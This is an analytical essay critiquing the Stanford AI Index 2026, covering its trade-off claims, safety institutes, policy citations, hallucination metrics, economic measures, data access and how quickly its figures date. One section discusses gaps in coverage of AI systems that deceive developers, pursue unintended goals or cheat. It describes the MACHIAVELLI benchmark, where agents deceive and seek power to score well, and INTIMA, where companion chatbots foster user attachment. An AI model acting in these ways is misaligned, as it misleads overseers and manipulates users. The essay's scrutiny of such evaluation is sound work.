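One of the chapter's eight headlines is that dimensions such as safety, fairness and privacy are "at odds with one another". According to the supporting text, training techniques aimed at improving one "consistently degraded others". Stanford HAI cites three studies for this.

Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of facial images, targeting fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time. To protect privacy, they used differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that nobody can identify an individual's data. Privacy improved, but fairness and explainability got worse, and accuracy fell by up to 33 percentage points. However, training on more varied images to improve robustness also improved explainability and accuracy, with only minor losses in privacy and fairness. This second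 result does not fit the phrase "consistently degraded" well.

Cecchini and colleagues (2024) compared 11 existing language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. GPT-4 came first on both robustness and accuracy, while Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output. The researchers did not retrain any model to see whether improving one property affected the others, so the models' different strengths could simply be due to their developers' different priorities.

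Wasif and colleagues (2025) studied federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without exchanging their data. In a test on Alzheimer's scans, stronger differential privacy cut accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and hospitals with less data were affected most. Two methods that used encryption kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power.

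Two of the three studies are good evidence that differential privacy can reduce a model's performance, especially for groups with little data. The evidence for a general conflict between dimensions is much weaker. The studies barely address safety, the first dimension in the headline, and their closest measure of it is the toxicity score. Stanford HAI does say that the studies cover specific tasks rather than general-purpose systems, but it says so at the end of the chapter and not in the headline.

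### Safety institutes and research

Stanford HAI says safety is the dimension where institutions have grown fastest. AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and advise on policy. The chapter lists operating institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel, and others launched or in development. It uses the British institute's current name, the AI Security Institute, but an outdated name for the American one, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

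The chapter treats the spread of these institutes as a sign of progress on safety. A map can show which governments have an institute, but not whether each institute still focuses on safety, how many staff it has or whether developers give it access to their models.

The number of papers on security and safety at six leading AI conferences rose 23% in 2025, to 641. The chapter calls this the "fastest growing" area of responsible AI research, but papers on privacy and data governance rose 33% in its own figures, from a smaller base. Responsible AI as a whole has stayed at around 8% of papers at the general conferences, so the growth of the field accounts for much of the increase.

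### Misaligned goals, deception and cheating

The largest gap in the 2026 chapter's coverage is the behavior of AI systems that act on their own. The chapter has no section on models that pursue unintended goals, deceive their developers or cheat on tasks, and no results from tests for such behavior. It mentions developers' internal "alignment testing" only in passing. Two of the nine tests in the reporting table, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, measure whether a model can manipulate someone in conversation, but the chapter gives no scores for either.

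The nearest thing to data is a McKinsey survey item, added in 2025, on "autonomous/unintended system actions". Of the organizations surveyed, 44% considered this a relevant risk and 29% were actively working to reduce it. These figures show that businesses are worried, but not how often such actions occur.

The chapter includes some evidence on how chatbots treat people who confide in them. For the INTIMA benchmark, researchers gave four models 368 prompts of the kind that people send to AI companions. The models encouraged attachment, for example by acting human or agreeing when they shouldn't, more often than they set boundaries. This is a safety concern, but a different one from an agent misleading its developer during a task.

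Earlier editions had more on the subject. In 2024 Reuel featured MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark made of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games. It measures how often AI agents deceive others, seek power or cause harm while pursuing a high score, and the results showed that agents often had to choose between scoring well and behaving ethically. The 2025 edition had a special section on the risks of AI agents. The 2026 chapter covered neither topic, although the Index was by then tracking how well agents carry out tasks on a computer. The report therefore shows that agents have become much more capable, but it does not show whether they have become more trustworthy.

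In 2025 Reuel noted that outside evaluators such as Apollo Research and METR test only selected models, and that other researchers cannot widely validate their findings. This makes it hard to chart such evidence for every major developer and update the chart each year, which is a practical reason to leave it out. But the 2026 chapter included single studies of facial-image classifiers and companion chatbots, so it could have described a few studies of deception too.

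## How is the Index used in policy debate, and what do its critics say?

The Indian government offers the clearest examples of officials using the AI Index. India came third in the 2025 release of the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, HAI's ranking of countries. In one document, the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, calls India "the world's third most AI-competitive nation" and presents such rankings as recognition of the country's progress. In another, it cites the ranking alongside the Index report's finding that AI skills are 2.5 times as common in India as the global average for the same occupations.

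A Press Information Bureau document on training cites India's lead in AI hiring growth, about 33% a year, while describing government support for 500 doctoral students and 5,000 postgraduates. But a country that starts from a small base can lead in growth and still hire far fewer AI workers than others.

State politicians use the ranking too. According to Lokmat Times' *India jumps to No. 3 on Global AI Vibrancy Index*, a minister in Karnataka called the state "a key contributor to this momentum". The minister also said the ranking measures policy, among other things. If it does, a government may gain points for adopting AI policies and then cite its rank as evidence that those policies work.

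India's third-place score was much closer to fifth place than to second. The Hitavada's *India* (2025) gives the United States 78.6 points, China 36.95 and India 21.59. Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025) gives South Korea 17.24 and the United Kingdom 16.64. India had climbed from seventh in a year, but the countries below it were so close that a modest change in the data or the weights could presumably move it back down.

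Governments also have other rankings, so an official who dislikes a country's place in one can cite another. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) reviews nine AI indexes, including ones on government readiness, responsible AI and democratic values.

In the United States, witnesses have presented such figures to Congress. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution cited the 2025 Index in September 2025. Her footnote cites it alongside an article from *The Economist* on "sovereign" AI, but gives no page number (Turner Lee 2025, *Turner Lee Oversight Testimony*). The Index is several hundred pages long, so a legislator would struggle to check the claim.

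In April 2026, HAI announced that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". That month, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited a different measure to a House committee on China, Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Mahmood urged Congress to act against what the testimony described as China's illicit campaign to acquire American AI. HAI's finding concerns which answers users prefer, and Epoch AI's concerns how long Chinese developers take to catch up, so the two are compatible, but a witness who wants to protect an American lead has good reason to cite the one that shows a lead.

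Stanford HAI writes that governments, research institutions and companies around the world rely on the report. The examples above show that officials and witnesses cite it, but not that they rely on it. In the Indian documents, the figures support policies that the government already had. Evidence of influence would be, for example, a budget record showing that officials chose a different option because of a number in the Index.

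### How figures change on the way to readers

Officials and journalists often read a summary, or a summary of a summary, and each round of summarizing introduces errors. For example, the highlights of the 2026 responsible AI chapter combine results from two unrelated tests under one headline about knowledge and belief. Stanford HAI first reports that "hallucination rates across 26 top models range from 22% to 94%", and in the next sentence that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 98.2% to 64.4%.

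The hallucination rates are from AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built from 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, such as law, health and software. Models answer without search tools, and the instructions tell them to decline if they are not confident. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The rate is calculated as follows:

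Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Correct answers do not appear in the formula at all. The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, and not how often it is wrong overall. The last column here works out the second figure from the scores that Jackson and colleagues report:

| Model | Correct answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as share of all questions |
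|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 49% |

A model with a rate of 94% that answered half the questions correctly would give wrong answers to 47% of all the questions. The Decoder, a technology news site, explained that a high rate indicates "overconfidence, not ignorance". Stanford HAI says a lower rate implies that a model is more knowledgeable or better at knowing when it is unsure, but only the second part is right. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low rate because it usually declined to guess, although it knew much less than the other two.

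The test's main score, the Omniscience Index, is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and scaled to run from -100 to 100. Its designers acknowledge that a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 they tested.

GPT-4o's result comes from *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), which presents KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief. One of its tasks has the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where p is a true or false statement. The correct answer is yes either way, because the question is about the speaker's belief. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when the statement was true but only 64.4% when it was false. When the false belief was someone else's, it was correct about 87% of the time.

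When a model fails the task, it has typically failed to acknowledge that the user believes a statement because the statement is false. This is not hallucination. Someone who reads in the highlights that "performance collapses" when a user holds a false belief could easily conclude that models adopt the user's mistake, which is nearly the opposite of what happens.

The body of the chapter describes the two tests separately, but HAI's highlights confusingly put their results side by side, and a summary from the United Nations University treated them as one experiment. *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us About the State* gives the range of 22% to 94% as the result of a "striking new benchmark" on knowledge and belief, and then gives GPT-4o's accuracy "on this test".

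UNU also writes that six developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, were within 25 points of each other on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026. This contradicts the Index, which reports that Anthropic's model led and the best Chinese model was 39 points behind it. Other retellings omit a qualifier. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) says performance on SWE-bench Verified rose "from 60 to nearly 100 percent", but the Index's figure was nearly 100% of the human baseline.

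The Index has changed at least one figure after publication. The April version of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) suggested that the water used in a year to run GPT-4o might exceed the drinking needs of 12 million people. Later copies of the full report give 1.2 million. A summary by Business Data Solutions dated April 30 already has the smaller figure, so HAI probably fixed the mistake within weeks. Lynch's article of April 13 now also says 1.2 million, with no note of a correction. AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* still says 12 million. A dated list of corrections would have helped AlgeriaTech's readers find out that the figure was ten times too high.

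There is also a discrepancy in the share of people using generative AI in the United Arab Emirates, which the full report puts at 64% and Lynch's article at 54%, the figure UNU repeats.

### Activity and value

A more basic objection is that the Index measures the wrong things, however accurately. Jeffrey Funk, a writer on technology bubbles, and Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, made this case against the 2019 edition in *Stanford's AI Index Report*, published in Mind Matters in March 2020.

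Funk and Smith started with the dot-com boom, when investors who could not find profits counted website traffic instead. One popular measure was "hits", the number of files that visitors' browsers requested. Each image on a page counted as a hit, so companies put dozens of images on their pages, which raised hits without necessarily raising readership or profit.

They saw the same weakness in the Index's highlights, such as a rise of more than 300% in AI papers over twenty years and a 41% rise in expected attendance at the largest AI conference. Such numbers go up when a field is fashionable, whether or not it produces anything useful. They also rejected Stanford's early comparison of the Index with GDP, which measures productivity when divided by hours worked. They called the Index a "well-intentioned hodgepodge" and wanted evidence of whether AI made people more productive, and in which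 industries.

The Index has since supplied some of it. The 2026 report cites studies in which AI made customer support staff and software developers 14% to 26% more productive, but helped less, or lowered productivity, in work that required more judgment. It also reports that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers has kept growing.

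The most direct answer to Funk and Smith is an estimate of consumer surplus, the difference between what people are willing to pay for something and what they do pay. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026) estimates American consumers' annual surplus from generative AI at $172 billion by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. GDP would miss most of this because most of the tools are free or nearly free.

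The estimate can only be rough, because nobody can observe what people would pay for a product they get for free. It also leaves out harm to third parties, such as workers who lose their jobs or people who fall for AI-assisted scams. The value to the median user tripled over a period when the total rose by only 54%. Unless the number of users fell, the average value per user rose by at most 54%, so the value to the median user must have started far below the average and moved closer to it. That is plausible for a technology spreading beyond enthusiasts, but the data could also be noisy.

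Funk and Smith's point about measurement is therefore still partly valid. Studies of particular tasks do not add up to a figure for the whole economy, and the 2026 report's main findings still include many activity measures, such as investment, the number of data centers and the share of organizations that use AI. But activity measures are more useful than Funk and Smith recognized, because they can rise years before any benefit appears in economic statistics. In 2020, papers, investment and computing power were all growing quickly, while productivity data showed almost no sign of what was coming.

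Funk and Smith's doubts about AI itself now look mostly wrong. They wrote that AI had "feasted on low-hanging fruit" and was far from realizing its potential in fields such as law, engineering and health care. They also quoted Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, who said the rate of progress was unsustainable because the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold a year. By the 2026 edition, a Google model had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, AI agents were completing about 66% of tasks on a test of ordinary computer use, and doctors at several hospital systems were spending up to 83% less time writing notes. Funk and Smith were more accurate about self-driving cars, which now operate at scale in the United States and China but, according to UNU, only in favorable conditions and with remote human backup.

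But their argument about measurement doesn't depend on this forecast, because conference attendance would be a poor measure of AI's value no matter how well the technology turned out.

### Access to data

In an article published the week the 2026 report was released, Stefaan Verhulst, a co-founder of the governance research center The GovLab, objects to something the Index leaves out. The full text is on the website of Data Stewards (2026), a training program Verhulst founded, and The Living Library carries an excerpt titled *AI Summer, Data Winter*.

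Verhulst argues that the report captures an "AI summer" of investment and adoption but misses a "data winter", in which useful data are becoming harder to get. Because companies took their material to train models, website owners and other data holders are closing off access or selling it through private deals. University researchers and public agencies often can't afford the deals that large developers can. Verhulst writes that the Index tracks computing power, performance and investment in detail but gives data bottlenecks three pages.

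Those three pages are a partial reply, but they mostly cover whether developers will run out of text to train on, which Epoch AI projects could happen between 2026 and 2032, and whether AI-generated text can replace it. HAI found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully replace real data in the first stage of training, though mixing the two can speed up training by a factor of five to ten. Verhulst's main complaint is instead about who can access existing data; a developer with enough money could have plenty of text while everyone else has no access.

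The Index does measure part of this enclosure elsewhere in the chapter. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, developers released 80 without training code and open-sourced the code for only four. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also covers disclosure of training data. These figures describe how open developers are about their models, but they don't show whether a hospital, a newspaper archive or a social media company lets outside researchers use its records.

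Verhulst proposes five kinds of indicator to fill the gap:

- whether independent researchers can get training and evaluation data
- whether good real-world data sets exist for work in the public interest
- how open or closed data ecosystems are
- what legal and governance barriers stop organizations from sharing data across sectors
- whether intermediaries exist to help others reuse data

These would be worth having, but each needs a definition that works across countries and a source that can supply the data every year. "Degree of openness" could mean the share of websites that block AI companies' crawlers, the price of a license, or the number of government data sets online, and the three could move in different directions.

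Verhulst's suggestion that data shortages may limit AI's capabilities is less well supported. The same chapter describes OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks, though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters. HAI credits this to careful pruning and selection of OLMo's data, so developers may be able to get much more out of the data they already have.

### How quickly the report dates

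Some of the Index's figures are old by the time readers see them. GPT-4o's KaBLE scores come from an October 2024 preprint. Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) presented the research as new in November 2025, and HAI put the scores in its highlights in April 2026, about a year and a half after the preprint. The delay is even longer for the country ranking. India ranked third for 2024, and the government's Digital India website, last updated in November 2026, still features that ranking.

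Translation adds to the delay. HAI released the official Chinese edition on September 3, 2026. That day, Mao (2026), in *斯坦福《2026人工智能指数报告》*, reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed to 2.7%, a figure from March.

Benchmark scores can change greatly in six months. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. At launch, people could solve all of the environments, and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup. Anyone who used the spring result in the fall to argue that AI could not do this kind of reasoning would have been badly wrong. The tests also change. Artificial Analysis launched a revised version of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, so the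 latest scores may not be comparable with those in the Index.

The delay matters much less for slower trends. In 2020, developers released training code for about as many notable models as they withheld it for, but by 2025 they withheld it for 80 out of 95. Another six months of data would hardly change that trend, and a leaderboard that shows only the latest models could not reveal it. Likewise, the Index can report that no country has made meaningful progress on the gender gap in AI talent since 2010 only because it has data covering the whole period.

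Epoch AI keeps adding old models to its database as well as new ones, so HAI warns that the Index's yearly counts may not match those in the previous edition. Someone who compares the 2024 count from last year's report with the 2025 count from this year's could find a trend that is partly an effect of the revisions. Taking every year's count from the latest edition is safer.

The best score on a test can rise from under 1% to 79% in eight months. The seven-month lag between American and Chinese models that Mahmood cited could therefore at times mean a very large difference in ability, even if Arena's users rate the two countries' chatbots almost equally.
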